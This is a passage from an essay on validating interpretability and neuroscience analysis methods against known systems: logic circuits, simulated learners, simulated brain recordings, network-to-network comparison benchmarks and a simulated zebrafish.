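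### Predicting the effects of new interventions

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, argues that a model that correctly describes a system's parts and organisation is more useful in practice than one that only reproduces its normal behaviour, because it lets researchers predict what will happen if someone breaks, changes or rearranges the parts. On a known system, researchers can make those changes and score the predictions. Lindsay's graded scale likewise reserves its top level for methods whose insights a new experiment has confirmed.

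Only some interventions are informative. Craver describes experiments in which Daniel Povinelli had chimpanzees push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. When the tube had a trap in its floor, three of the seven chimpanzees learned to push from the end that kept the peanut away from the trap. They kept pushing from that end after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. Craver takes this as a sign that they had learned a crude rule without understanding what the trap did. That may be right, but the flipped tube is a weak test of it, because pushing from the same end still delivered the peanut, so even a chimpanzee that understood the trap would have had no reason to change.

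The same problem is easy to demonstrate in the adder. Replacing its final ∨ gate with a ⊕ gate doesn't change the output for any of the adder's eight possible inputs. The two gates differ only when both of their inputs are 1, which never happens here because one input is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and the other only when a and b differ.

A researcher has to intervene inside the circuit to tell the two versions apart. On the input (1,1,1), a ⊕ b is normally 0. Forcing it to 1 makes both inputs to the final gate 1, so the carry is 1 in the original and 0 in the altered version.

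| Description of the adder | Correct on all eight inputs | R | Predicted carry on (1,1,1) with a ⊕ b forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the gates | Yes | 0 | 1 (correct) |
| Copy with ⊕ in place of the final ∨ | Yes | 0 | 0 (wrong) |
| a + b + c | Yes | 1 | None |
| Eight-row lookup table | Yes | 1 | None |

Experiments that distinguish the two versions are fairly rare. A researcher could force each of the three gates before the final one to 1 on each of the eight inputs, but only five of these 24 experiments give different carries in the two versions. Forcing the gates to 0 never does, because it cannot make both inputs to the final gate 1. A lesion study that only forced gates to 0 therefore could not distinguish the versions, even if it covered all eight inputs.

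### When several explanations pass

An explanation is *identifiable* if the available observations and interventions rule out competing explanations. Researchers cannot identify the adder's final gate from its outputs, even if they also silence gates, but they can once they are also able to switch gates on.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an even smaller example, a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs A ∨ B. An explanation includes some of these nodes and sets the rest to 0. A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation leaves A and B tied and rules out the pair, which is the correct answer because the real network uses both. Interventions can show that the single-node explanations are wrong. If A is forced to 1 when X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but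 the explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only A in the same way. This works because the researchers knew which interventions would separate the pathways, and a researcher studying a real model usually doesn't.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the standard criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained very small networks to compute logic functions, so that they could list and test the possible explanations. Their main example computed XOR and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still gave every answer correctly with everything else removed. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates whose values matched the neurons' activity, and found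 an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for ⊕ and looking for groups of neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and compared the outputs. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

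Interventions distinguished the two adders but not these algorithms. One likely reason is that everybody agrees which wire in the adder carries a ⊕ b and which voltages mean 0 and 1, whereas in a trained network the researcher chooses which neurons stand for a step and how to translate their activity into 0s and 1s. That freedom lets more than one algorithm fit the network.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations but did not eliminate the problem. Selecting the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

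The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, since two circuits that differ by one connection count as separate. This caveat doesn't apply to the two algorithms, which describe different computations. The networks were also tiny and their tasks artificial. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would.

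Later studies of language models reached different conclusions about how much the rival explanations matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits with different components that were functionally interchangeable. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models, and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It may not matter much which circuit a method returns if the alternatives are interchangeable, but if they aren't, two researchers could reach different conclusions about the same model, and both conclusions could pass the usual checks. Without ground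 truth, these studies cannot establish which circuit, if any, is the real mechanism.

Requiring a unique explanation may be too strict. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They suggest that an explanation could be good enough if it lets people predict and control the system. One could defend the altered adder in a similar way, because the input that reveals the alteration, two 1s at the final gate, never occurs in a working circuit.

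But it can occur in a broken one. If the a ⊕ b gate sticks at 1, the original adder gets the carry wrong on one of the eight inputs, and the altered version gets it wrong on two. The difference matters only if the researcher needs to predict the effects of damage.

Researchers should therefore decide before a test which interventions an answer must predict correctly, and give equal credit to all answers that do. Otherwise, a method that reports ⊕ for the final gate loses credit for disagreeing with the design, even if none of its possible measurements could distinguish ⊕ from the designed gate. Faithfulness scores are too weak for this purpose because different circuits can reproduce the outputs equally well.

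### Level, purpose and intelligibility

Researchers cannot use a known system to determine which level of description they should want. The account of the processor that Jonas and Kording hoped to recover largely ignores individual transistors, which suits somebody studying how a machine computes. A manufacturer investigating why chips fail in the heat would need an account that includes the transistors. Craver argues that the context of a question determines how much detail a satisfactory answer needs, but that once the question is fixed, the relevance of a particular detail is objective. Researchers can therefore score an answer against a known system only after they have chosen the question.

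A system's purpose is also hard to infer from its parts. The adder's carry is the majority vote of its three inputs, and engineers use the same function to combine three copies of a signal when one may be faulty. Its sum is a parity bit, which is used to detect errors in transmitted data. The same five gates could therefore serve as an adder or as an error-handling circuit. A researcher who recovered every gate would still have to examine the surrounding machine to learn which purpose they served.

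Cases like this support the advice of Krakauer and colleagues to analyse behaviour first. Without that analysis, they argue, neuroscientists cannot choose among the countless patterns in their recordings. They criticise the microprocessor study for not testing any hypothesis about what the chip had to accomplish. In their view, even completely recording a whole game and analysing it with better algorithms would not have revealed the chip's design. An engineer trying to copy the machine would first study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then investigate how the chip produces this behaviour.

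Krakauer and colleagues' best evidence is the barn owl. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed delay lines and coincidence detectors as a way to locate sounds, and physiologists later found much of what he had predicted in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recording and anatomy alone would have produced such a complete explanation. But the gerbil locates sounds differently, so analysing behaviour could suggest an algorithm without establishing which one an animal uses.

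Analysing behaviour first isn't always necessary. Efe and colleagues' language models usually recovered a readable design from a circuit's gates, with all the names removed and no specification of what the circuit was for. But the models had a large advantage, because they could already write hardware designs and recognise standard parts such as counters and adders. Neuroscientists have no comparable stock of standard parts to look for in the brain, and studying behaviour is one way to build one.

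Whether people find an explanation intelligible is separate from whether it is correct. Craver imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside the cell produce nerve impulses. The students follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but they have only the illusion of understanding nerve impulses. Craver sees a subtler danger in words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which scientists often use as placeholders for an activity that nobody has worked out yet. This is harmless until they forget that the activity is still unexplained.

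The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Trout notes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that both scientists and laypeople take the feeling as a cue of correctness, although a bad explanation can produce it and a good one may not. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists tend to overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is.

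A known system can expose some of these illusions. Someone who accepts "the a ∧ b gate encodes carrying" as an explanation of the adder might expect no carry with that gate stuck at 0, but on the input (0,1,1) the carry is still 1. A correct explanation can also be unintelligible. A complete list of the chip's transistors and connections is accurate, yet few people could use it to work out what the processor will do next. Researchers have to test intelligibility by giving people the explanation and seeing what they can do with it, and the result will depend on the people. An electrical engineer reads the adder's formula at a glance, while a newcomer has to go through the table row by row. Craver accepts that some mechanisms may have too many interacting parts for any one person to grasp, but holds that they still have explanations. A method could recover such a mechanism in full without making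 it intelligible to anyone.

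## Recovering known parameters and models from simulated data

Psychologists and neuroscientists already routinely test some of their methods on known systems. The method usually has to recover only a number, such as how fast a person learns, or a signal, such as the times at which a cell fired, not a mechanism.

### Parameter recovery

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is the standard account for researchers who fit mathematical models to people's choices. In its running example, a gambling task, a participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines, which pay out on 20% and 80% of plays, and has to learn from experience which is better.

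A common model of this learning has two parameters. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far each result shifts the participant's estimate Q of a machine's value:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The reward is 1 or 0, and Q starts at 0 for both machines. The second parameter, β, controls how consistently the participant picks the machine with the higher Q. With two machines, A and B, the probability of choosing A is

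P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

At β = 0 the participant chooses either machine with equal probability, and at a very high β the participant almost always takes the machine that seems better. To fit the model, researchers search for the α and β that make the observed choices most probable.

In *parameter recovery*, Wilson and Collins pick values for the parameters α and β, simulate a participant with those values, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the original values. A weak match means that the code has a bug, which they say is fairly likely in their experience, or that the experiment cannot determine the parameters.

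This model illustrates the second problem. Suppose one simulated participant learns slowly but chooses consistently (α = 0.2, β = 5), and another learns fast but chooses erratically (α = 0.5, β = 2). Both try machine A and win. The first then has Q_A = 0.2 and the second 0.5, but multiplying by β gives 1 in both cases, so both choose A next with probability 0.73. An experiment that stopped there could not distinguish them, however many people took part. The table shows what happens if A is the only machine they play and it keeps paying out.

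| Payouts from A so far | P(A), α = 0.2 and β = 5 | P(A), α = 0.5 and β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

After two payouts, the first participant is only 1.05 times as likely as the second to choose A again, so that choice is almost no evidence of which participant made it. After ten payouts, Q_A is close to 1 for both, so β alone determines the choice, and the second participant is about ten times as likely to switch to B. Longer experiments therefore help separate the two parameters.

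Wilson and Collins recommend checking for such trade-offs. If researchers draw the simulated α and β independently but the recovered values are correlated, the fit is trading off one parameter against the other. Somebody who then compares patients with healthy volunteers could mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in learning. A different experiment or a rewritten model sometimes removes the trade-off. Where it can't be avoided, they recommend reporting it.

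In Wilson and Collins's own test, with 1,000 simulated participants, the estimates agreed fairly well with the true values, but β was recovered best between about 1 and 10. According to the formula, a participant whose Q values match the true payout rates would choose the worse machine about 2.5 times in 1,000 choices at β = 10 and less than once in 100,000 at β = 20, so values of 20 and 40 would produce practically the same data. When β is very low, the choices are close to coin flips whatever the participant has learned, so they contain little information about α. Poor recovery at these extremes doesn't matter if real participants fall between them, so Wilson and Collins advise matching the simulated range to the range found in real data. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* (2023), on a test of automatic associations, does this by simulating from the values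 already fitted to its participants.

Researchers usually measure recovery by the correlation *r* between true and recovered values. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* (2024) calls recovery poor below 0.5, fair up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025) reported *r* = 0.948 for its learning rate across 200 simulated datasets, which is excellent on this scale. But a correlation can miss systematic error. A method that doubled every learning rate would still score a perfect 1, so Wilson and Collins also recommend plotting the recovered values against the true ones.

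Failures can be more informative than these high scores. In a set of tasks for measuring motivation, *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (2026) recovered the average value that people placed on a group of items, but not how much the value varied from item to item. When the researchers repeated the test without noise, recovery of the averages improved further but the variability remained hard to recover, which suggests that the model had more parameters than the task could determine. More of the same data would probably not have fixed this.

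### Model recovery

Researchers often want to know which of several models best describes people's behaviour. To check whether their comparison method can identify the correct model, they simulate data from each candidate, fit all the candidates to every dataset and record the proportion of each model's datasets for which each candidate is selected. In the resulting table, called a *confusion matrix*, each row is the model that generated the data and each column is the model selected. A perfect method has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

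Wilson and Collins did this for five models of the slot-machine task. One chose at random, one stayed after a win and switched after a loss, and one was the learning model above. A fourth tended to repeat its past choices whether or not they had paid, and the fifth combined learning with repetition. They picked winners by the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln(T) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, T the number of choices, and L the probability of the observed choices under the best-fitting parameters. The lowest score wins. The first term is a penalty, because a model with more parameters fits almost any data better. With 1,000 choices the penalty is severe. The combined model has two more parameters than the learning model, so it wins only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable.

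When the simulated choices were noisy, the random model won every time it had generated the data, while the combined model won only 30% of the time on its own data. Even so, a win for the combined model is stronger evidence that it generated the data. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, the winning model has a 97% chance of having generated the data when it is the combined model, but only a 54% chance when it is the random model. These figures imply that, on data from other models, the random model won about 21% of the time on average and the combined model well under 1% of the time. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities an *inversion matrix*, and it applies Bayes' rule in the same way as the earlier calculation about false alarms.

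The matrix also depends on the parameters used in the simulation. When Wilson and Collins raised every β by 1, which made the choices less noisy, the models became much easier to tell apart. A confusion matrix computed with convenient parameters could therefore make a model comparison look more reliable than it is. To avoid this, *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) simulated 12 models with parameters estimated from its participants, and recovered nearly all of them, including the two selected using the real data. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* (2023) made the test harder, and good results more convincing, by choosing settings at which the rival models made very similar predictions, with correlations of about 0.93.

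### When the fitted model is wrong

Parameter recovery does not use participants' choices, except perhaps to set the range of parameter values. Suppose that real people never learn the machines' values and just repeat old choices. The learning model will still return an α and a β for each of them, and the recovery test will still succeed, because it runs on simulated people who learn exactly as the model assumes. The test shows that the fitting procedure works if the model is true, but gives no evidence that the model is true. Wilson and Collins call a true model the best case a modeller could hope for, but one unlikely ever to occur, since the mind is probably much more complicated than any model.

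In an example from Wilson and Collins, simulated participants have a bias towards the machine on the left, which works like an addition to its Q value. With β = 5, a bias of 0.4 and Q values that match the payout rates, participants choose the better machine 99% of the time when it is on the left but only 73% of the time when it is on the right. A model without a bias term has to fit both figures with a single β. If each side is better equally often, the best-fitting β is about 3.1, so participants seem less consistent than they are. A recovery test on data simulated without the bias would not have revealed this error. When Wilson and Collins fitted the biased participants with and without a bias term, they found that including it greatly improved the recovery of α and β.

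Model recovery tests several candidate models, but the true one may not be among them. A better safeguard is to simulate the winning model with its fitted parameters and check whether it behaves like the participants. Wilson and Collins describe an example from Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, in which a simulated learner does a task where the good option becomes the bad one halfway through. A model that repeats past choices fitted the learner's data better than one that stays after wins and switches after losses, because the learner often repeated its choices. But when the researchers simulated the repeating model, its choices did not depend on rewards, so it could not switch when the good option changed.

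### Simulated brain recordings

Simulated recordings partly avoid this problem because the data come from a biophysical model of neurons and electrodes, not from the analysis method's own equations.

Głąbska, Chintaluri and Wójcik (2016), in *Collection of Simulated Data from a Thalamocortical Network Model*, published 28 such datasets. They simulated a column of rat cortex with its inputs from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The full version has 3,560 neurons of 14 types, each divided into dozens of segments. The files contain each cell's shape and position, each spike, and the voltage and current at every segment. Anyone can then place imaginary electrodes in the tissue and calculate what they would record:

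voltage = (1 / 4πσ) × the sum over segments of (current / distance)

Here σ is the tissue's conductivity, set at 0.3 siemens per metre. A current of 1 nanoampere at a distance of 100 micrometres contributes about 2.7 microvolts, and so does a current of 2 nanoamperes at 200 micrometres. The voltage at a single electrode is therefore not enough to tell them apart. Current source density analysis estimates the currents from the voltages at many electrodes, and the simulation provides the true currents for scoring those estimates.

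Głąbska and colleagues also used the data to validate a method that divides a recording into contributions from different layers of cortex. To get the true contributions, they recorded the spikes of the full network, disconnected its cells, and replayed the spikes of one population at a time. No laboratory experiment could do this, because silencing the other connections in a living brain would also change the remaining population's activity.

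In the simulation, the input that cells receive through their synapses drove the slow part of the voltage, called the local field potential, but active channels in the dendrites, the branches that receive this input, helped to shape it. This is a reason for caution with real recordings, where the slow signal is often taken to reflect synaptic input. Blocking the fast sodium currents, or all active channels in the cell bodies and axons, changed the simulated signal little. It changed more when the researchers also blocked the active channels in the dendrites. The largest contributions from individual types of current were about ten times as large as the total, because they mostly cancelled out.

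The LFPy software lets researchers build such simulations. In *Multimodal Modeling of Neural Network Activity*, Hagen, Næss and colleagues (2018) extended it to simulate signals from electrical and magnetic sensors outside the head, as well as from electrodes inside the brain. They list earlier studies that used detailed neuron models to test methods for sorting spikes by cell, classifying neurons, estimating firing rates and locating currents. They argue that the simulation need not closely match a particular experiment, because a method that is supposed to work generally should work on any biologically plausible network. Their own example network of 5,594 neurons produced a scalp signal of only about 0.1 microvolts, roughly a hundredth of what real electrodes pick up, probably because it had too few cells.

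The earlier problem can also arise here if a method assumes the same physics as the simulation. The formula above treats the tissue as infinite and uniform, so data simulated with it are an easy test for a method that makes the same assumption. Głąbska and colleagues store the currents separately so that users can substitute other tissue models, and LFPy can simulate tissue that conducts better in one direction than another.

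Neural networks can also generate the simulated data. Representational similarity analysis measures how differently a brain region responds to each pair of stimuli, then tests which model best predicts those differences. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) simulated brain data from the activity of deep networks, so they knew which model had generated each dataset. They used the simulations to check whether the error bars matched how much a model's score would vary across repeats of the experiment with new people and new stimuli.

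A common way to estimate that variation is to resample both people and stimuli from the existing data. Schütt and colleagues showed, by algebra and by simulation, that this counts the measurement noise three times. With invented figures, suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 4, differences between stimuli 3, and noise 2. The true total is 9. Resampling people alone gives 4 + 2 = 6 and resampling stimuli alone gives 3 + 2 = 5, because noise enters each time. Resampling both gives 4 + 3 + (3 × 2) = 13, which makes the error bars about 20% too wide. Their correction combines the three results:

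2 × (6 + 5) − 13 = 9

Error bars that are too wide make researchers miss real differences between models. That mistake is hard to notice on real data, because finding no difference could also mean that there is none.

The ground truth in this test is which network produced the data. It does not include how the network works, and the method is not meant to determine that.

### Before and after the microprocessor study

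Neuroscientists were testing methods on simulated data well before Jonas and Kording published their study of the chip in 2017. Stockholm hosted an international workshop on validating analysis methods in 2012, and Głąbska and colleagues and Hagen and colleagues both cite its report. Głąbska's group had used the simulated column to test a method by 2014. In April 2016, *A Framework for the Comparative Assessment of Neuronal Spike Sorting Algorithms* scored spike-sorting programs on artificial recordings made from real spike shapes and real background noise, with a known label for every spike. The thalamocortical collection appeared that November, when the press was already discussing the chip study, but the tests it describes are older.

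Wilson and Collins wrote after the chip study, but they codified existing practice. They cite earlier work for parameter recovery and note that statisticians have long checked fitted models by simulating data from them.

The practice was patchy, however. In an editorial on brain imaging, Tohka and his co-editors (2016) worried that excitement over new methods had made validation a secondary concern. Public infrastructure came later for some tasks. For example, Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020) built a website for comparing spike sorters, described in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*.

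Jonas and Kording asked the harder question of whether analysis methods can recover a mechanism. A perfect spike sorter identifies which cell fired and when, and a perfect current analysis shows where the current flowed. Jonas and Kording had the equivalent of both for every transistor from the start, but that was not enough to recover the mechanism. Methods that infer a circuit's wiring or dynamics from its activity come closer to doing so, and need their own tests.

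### Recommendations and requirements

Most written guidance recommends these tests without enforcing them. eLife's *Scientists outline 10 simple rules for the computational modelling of behavioural data*, the journal's announcement of Wilson and Collins's article, presents the rules as guidelines for avoiding pitfalls. Phadikar and colleagues recommend testing methods for combined EEG and fMRI on simulations with known sources before using real data. They cite a simulation test of one popular method, joint independent component analysis, as a model for testing the rest. They also want researchers to compare methods on shared public recordings and check the results against behaviour, such as reaction times. For models of reward learning, *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* (2024) finds that tasks, models and parameters differ from study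 to study, and calls for guidelines that set a standard protocol for assessing the reliability of fitted parameters.

Journals have more power to require tests on data with a known answer, but the policies of two prominent ones do not. On its *Method* page, Genome Biology says that authors should benchmark a computational method on synthetic data, or on other data with a known answer, "where possible". That is fairly strong advice, though from a genomics journal. PLOS Computational Biology, which publishes a good deal of neuroscience, requires authors to supply the data and code needed to reproduce their results, but the *Journal Information* page that sets this rule does not mention a test on a known system. On its *Methods* page, the journal expects thorough validation on real data and treats artificial data as a possible extra. A method for interpreting brain activity could therefore meet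 that standard without being tested on any case where the right answer was known.

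## Recovering mechanisms from simulated neural circuits

A model can accurately predict a brain circuit's activity without working the way the circuit does. In simulated circuits, where researchers know the mechanism, models with the wrong mechanism often predict activity very well. Yet neuroscientists often judge a model of a brain circuit by how well it predicts the circuit's activity.

### Identifying a network from its responses

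Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks artificial neural networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Some neuroscientists have used such comparisons to draw conclusions about the brain's wiring. For example, one group argued that the visual cortex relies on recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages, partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

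Han, Poggio and Cheung (*System Identification of Neural Systems*, 2023) tested whether prediction scores can support such conclusions. They replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew, and checked whether the usual measures would identify that architecture among a set of candidates. They describe this as similar in spirit to Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor.

The researchers had reason to doubt the scores, because many networks with very different architectures scored almost the same against real monkey recordings. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the scoring method could not distinguish them.

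They tested two popular measures. One, a *linear encoding model*, predicts each unit of the target network from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a candidate network. Researchers fit the weights on some images and test them on others. The candidate's score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses across the target's units, using the candidate's best layer.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, involves no fitting. It measures whether images that produce similar responses in the candidate also produce similar responses in the target. Let X hold the candidate's responses and Y the target's, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Then

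CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring all the entries of a matrix, adding them up and taking the square root. The result runs from 0 to 1.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the candidate has two uncorrelated units, one with nine times the variance of the other, and the target has a single unit that copies the lower-variance one. The encoding model can predict the target perfectly by giving the higher-variance unit zero weight, so it scores 1. CKA is only 1/√82, or about 0.11, because the higher-variance unit has no match in the target.

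Han and colleagues used six networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S is recurrent, ViT-B/32 is a transformer that uses attention to combine distant parts of the image, and MLP-Mixer alternates between mixing information across patches and across features. Each network served as the target in turn. The matching candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where it was an exact copy. Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, far more than the few hundred neurons in a typical recording. There was no noise, and the candidates always included the matching network.

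The encoding model chose the right network for most target layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong network had the higher median. The results are given layer by layer, with no overall hit rate. Some layers of ResNet18 looked most like CORnet-S, so a researcher would have inferred recurrent connections in a network that has none. The neuroscientists had made the same inference about the visual cortex.

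CKA ranked the right network first for every target, although some wrong networks scored almost as high. The gap widened when Han and colleagues included every unit in the target layers.

That success depended on having the target's exact architecture among the candidates, which will not happen with a brain. A neuroscientist is more likely to ask whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's own architecture, and tested for a statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

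| Target | Layers | No significant difference (encoding model) | No significant difference (CKA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, convolutional | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34, convolutional | 18 | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16, transformer | 24 | 1 | 7 |

The encoding model failed to separate the groups in 10 of the 54 layers, and CKA failed in 15. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially in almost all layers, including those where the averages differed. Someone who compared one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

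The choice of images mattered as well. To measure how far the matching candidate stood out, Han and colleagues used an *identifiability index*:

index = (matching score − average of the other scores) / (matching score + average of the other scores)

If the match scores 0.9 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2. The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, for every target. This held even in the early layers, although Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for the early visual areas. Some of the difference may come from the number of images, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 in each of the other sets.

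AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different starting point, and sometimes slightly better. This is the most awkward result for leaderboards, because if a network can't predict another network with the same architecture any better than it predicts a brain, a higher score against the brain would be weak evidence about architecture. Han and colleagues want researchers to test architecture separately, with anatomical experiments or with images designed to distinguish particular designs. For example, a network with only local connections should not respond to interactions between distant parts of an image, while a densely connected one could.

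I would not read this as showing that prediction scores are useless.

The encoding model was right for most layers, and networks built to mimic the known properties of the primary visual cortex scored highest for that area. But a small lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence for any particular wiring.

### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) cite the microprocessor study and Han and colleagues as earlier work on the same problem, but object that chips and generic artificial networks differ fundamentally from nervous systems. Their known system is simZFish, a simulation of a zebrafish larva that other researchers built from anatomical and physiological findings.

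The simulated fish is 4 mm long, with cameras for eyes and a jointed body that swims through simulated water. Like a real larva, it turns and swims to follow a moving pattern, which keeps it from drifting. The part of its brain under study has 36 units. Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes and hold on to them for a while. They feed 24 late units, which respond to particular combinations of motion in the two eyes, and these feed four command units that control swimming and turning. The rule for an early unit is

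new activity = (1 − α) × old activity + α × visual drive

where α is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 during a swim, so that the fish partly ignores the motion its own tail beats cause.

Lueckmann and colleagues recorded every unit once per millisecond, for 400,000 samples in total, under four conditions. The pattern moved outward for both eyes, inward for both, outward for the left eye and inward for the right, or the reverse. They used three conditions to develop models and kept the fourth for a final test. A model had to predict the next 256 milliseconds of activity, using each prediction as input for the next.

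They first tested the true circuit. Its error was as low as the computer's arithmetic allowed when it received its visual input, but with that input set to zero, it did worse than a baseline they call the mean, which repeats each unit's last value. Under the rule above, a resting early unit without visual drive loses 1% of its activity every millisecond and has only about 8% left after 256 milliseconds. In the simulation, the pattern was still moving, so the activity continued and the baseline was closer to it.

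A benchmark that gives models only past activity could therefore rank the correct mechanism below a formula with no mechanism. ZAPBench, which Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski helped create, is open to this criticism. It uses whole-brain recordings from a real zebrafish larva.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong connections

Lueckmann and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write candidate models as Python programs. In each round of the search, a promising program was selected, the language model rewrote it, and the new version was trained and scored on its predictions. Each search covered up to 500 programs. The researchers instructed the language model to capture the underlying causal rules and warned it that the final test would contain unfamiliar visual patterns. But the score that guided the search used only the three familiar conditions.

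The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on familiar stimuli. On the new stimulus, its average error was about 2,800 times larger, at 0.14 on a scale where activity runs from 0 to 1.

The researchers also compared the model's mechanism with the true one in two ways. For *connectivity error*, they calculated how much a tiny change in each unit would alter every unit one millisecond later. For example, a resting early unit keeps 99% of a change to its own activity, so the true value is 0.99. They calculated these values with no visual input and averaged them over 11 states, each with all the units equally active at a level from 0 to 1. The averages form a 36 × 36 table, and the connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's table and the true one.

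*Impulse-response error* is the average absolute difference between the model's activity and the true circuit's. To measure it, they switched on one unit at a time, or all 36 together, and let the activity run for 256 steps without visual input, once with the fish at rest and once with it swimming.

The best program failed both tests. It largely missed the connections from early to late units and instead predicted the late units from their own past. This works well for prediction because activity changes little in a millisecond, but the real late units have no memory and compute their activity anew from the early ones. Carrying all 24 late units forward unchanged would by itself produce a connectivity error of √24, or about 4.9. After an impulse, the program also produced oscillations that the real circuit does not have.

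Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a map that showed which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory.

| | Best program without the map | Best program with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 |
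| Impulse-response error, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Impulse-response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The map cut connectivity error more than 30-fold and impulse-response error more than 5-fold. The new program also found the right pattern of excitation and inhibition between early and late units, with roughly the right relative strengths.

These improvements overstate what the search discovered, because the map supplied part of the answer. The instructions specified that late units do not depend on their own past, which ruled out the mistake the earlier program had made. That statement alone fixes 576 of the 1,296 numbers in the connectivity table at zero. The instructions also specified which visual signal drives each early unit, and that swimming changes how those units update, which a wiring diagram might not reveal. The search did discover the signs, the strengths and the rates of decay.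 Calculating the connectivity error only for the connections that the map left open would have measured these discoveries more fairly.

### What to change in real experiments

For work on real brains, Lueckmann and colleagues recommend giving models the recorded activity of sensory neurons, identified from a wiring diagram, and having them predict the activity of neurons downstream. They also recommend judging models mainly on new kinds of stimuli or on experiments that disturb the circuit, and building the known wiring into the models from the start.

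The case for including sensory input is strong, at least for circuits that the senses drive as directly as this one. Real recordings are harder to analyze, as the authors acknowledge, because unrecorded smells, sounds and touch may also drive the activity.

Testing on new stimuli is clearly better than testing on familiar ones, but their results suggest that it is not enough. Among the 50 highest-scoring programs from the search without the map, the median error on the new stimulus was 0.008, about 17 times lower than the top program's. The median connectivity error was 7.58, hardly better than the top program's 8.33. So most of these programs had far lower errors on the new stimulus, even though their connections were almost as wrong. Disturbing the circuit directly would probably be a stricter test, for the same reason that forcing a gate to 1 exposed the altered adder when its ordinary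 outputs could not.

The advice about wiring will soon be tested on real data, since a map of the connections in the ZAPBench fish is due for release. The idea is plausible even though the roundworm's complete wiring diagram has not explained its behaviour, because here the wiring only narrows the set of possible mechanisms and the recordings are used to choose among them. However, the conditions in the simulation were very favourable, since the researchers recorded every unit without noise and the map had no errors. They leave noisier and incomplete recordings to future work.

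### Good reconstructions with the wrong dynamics

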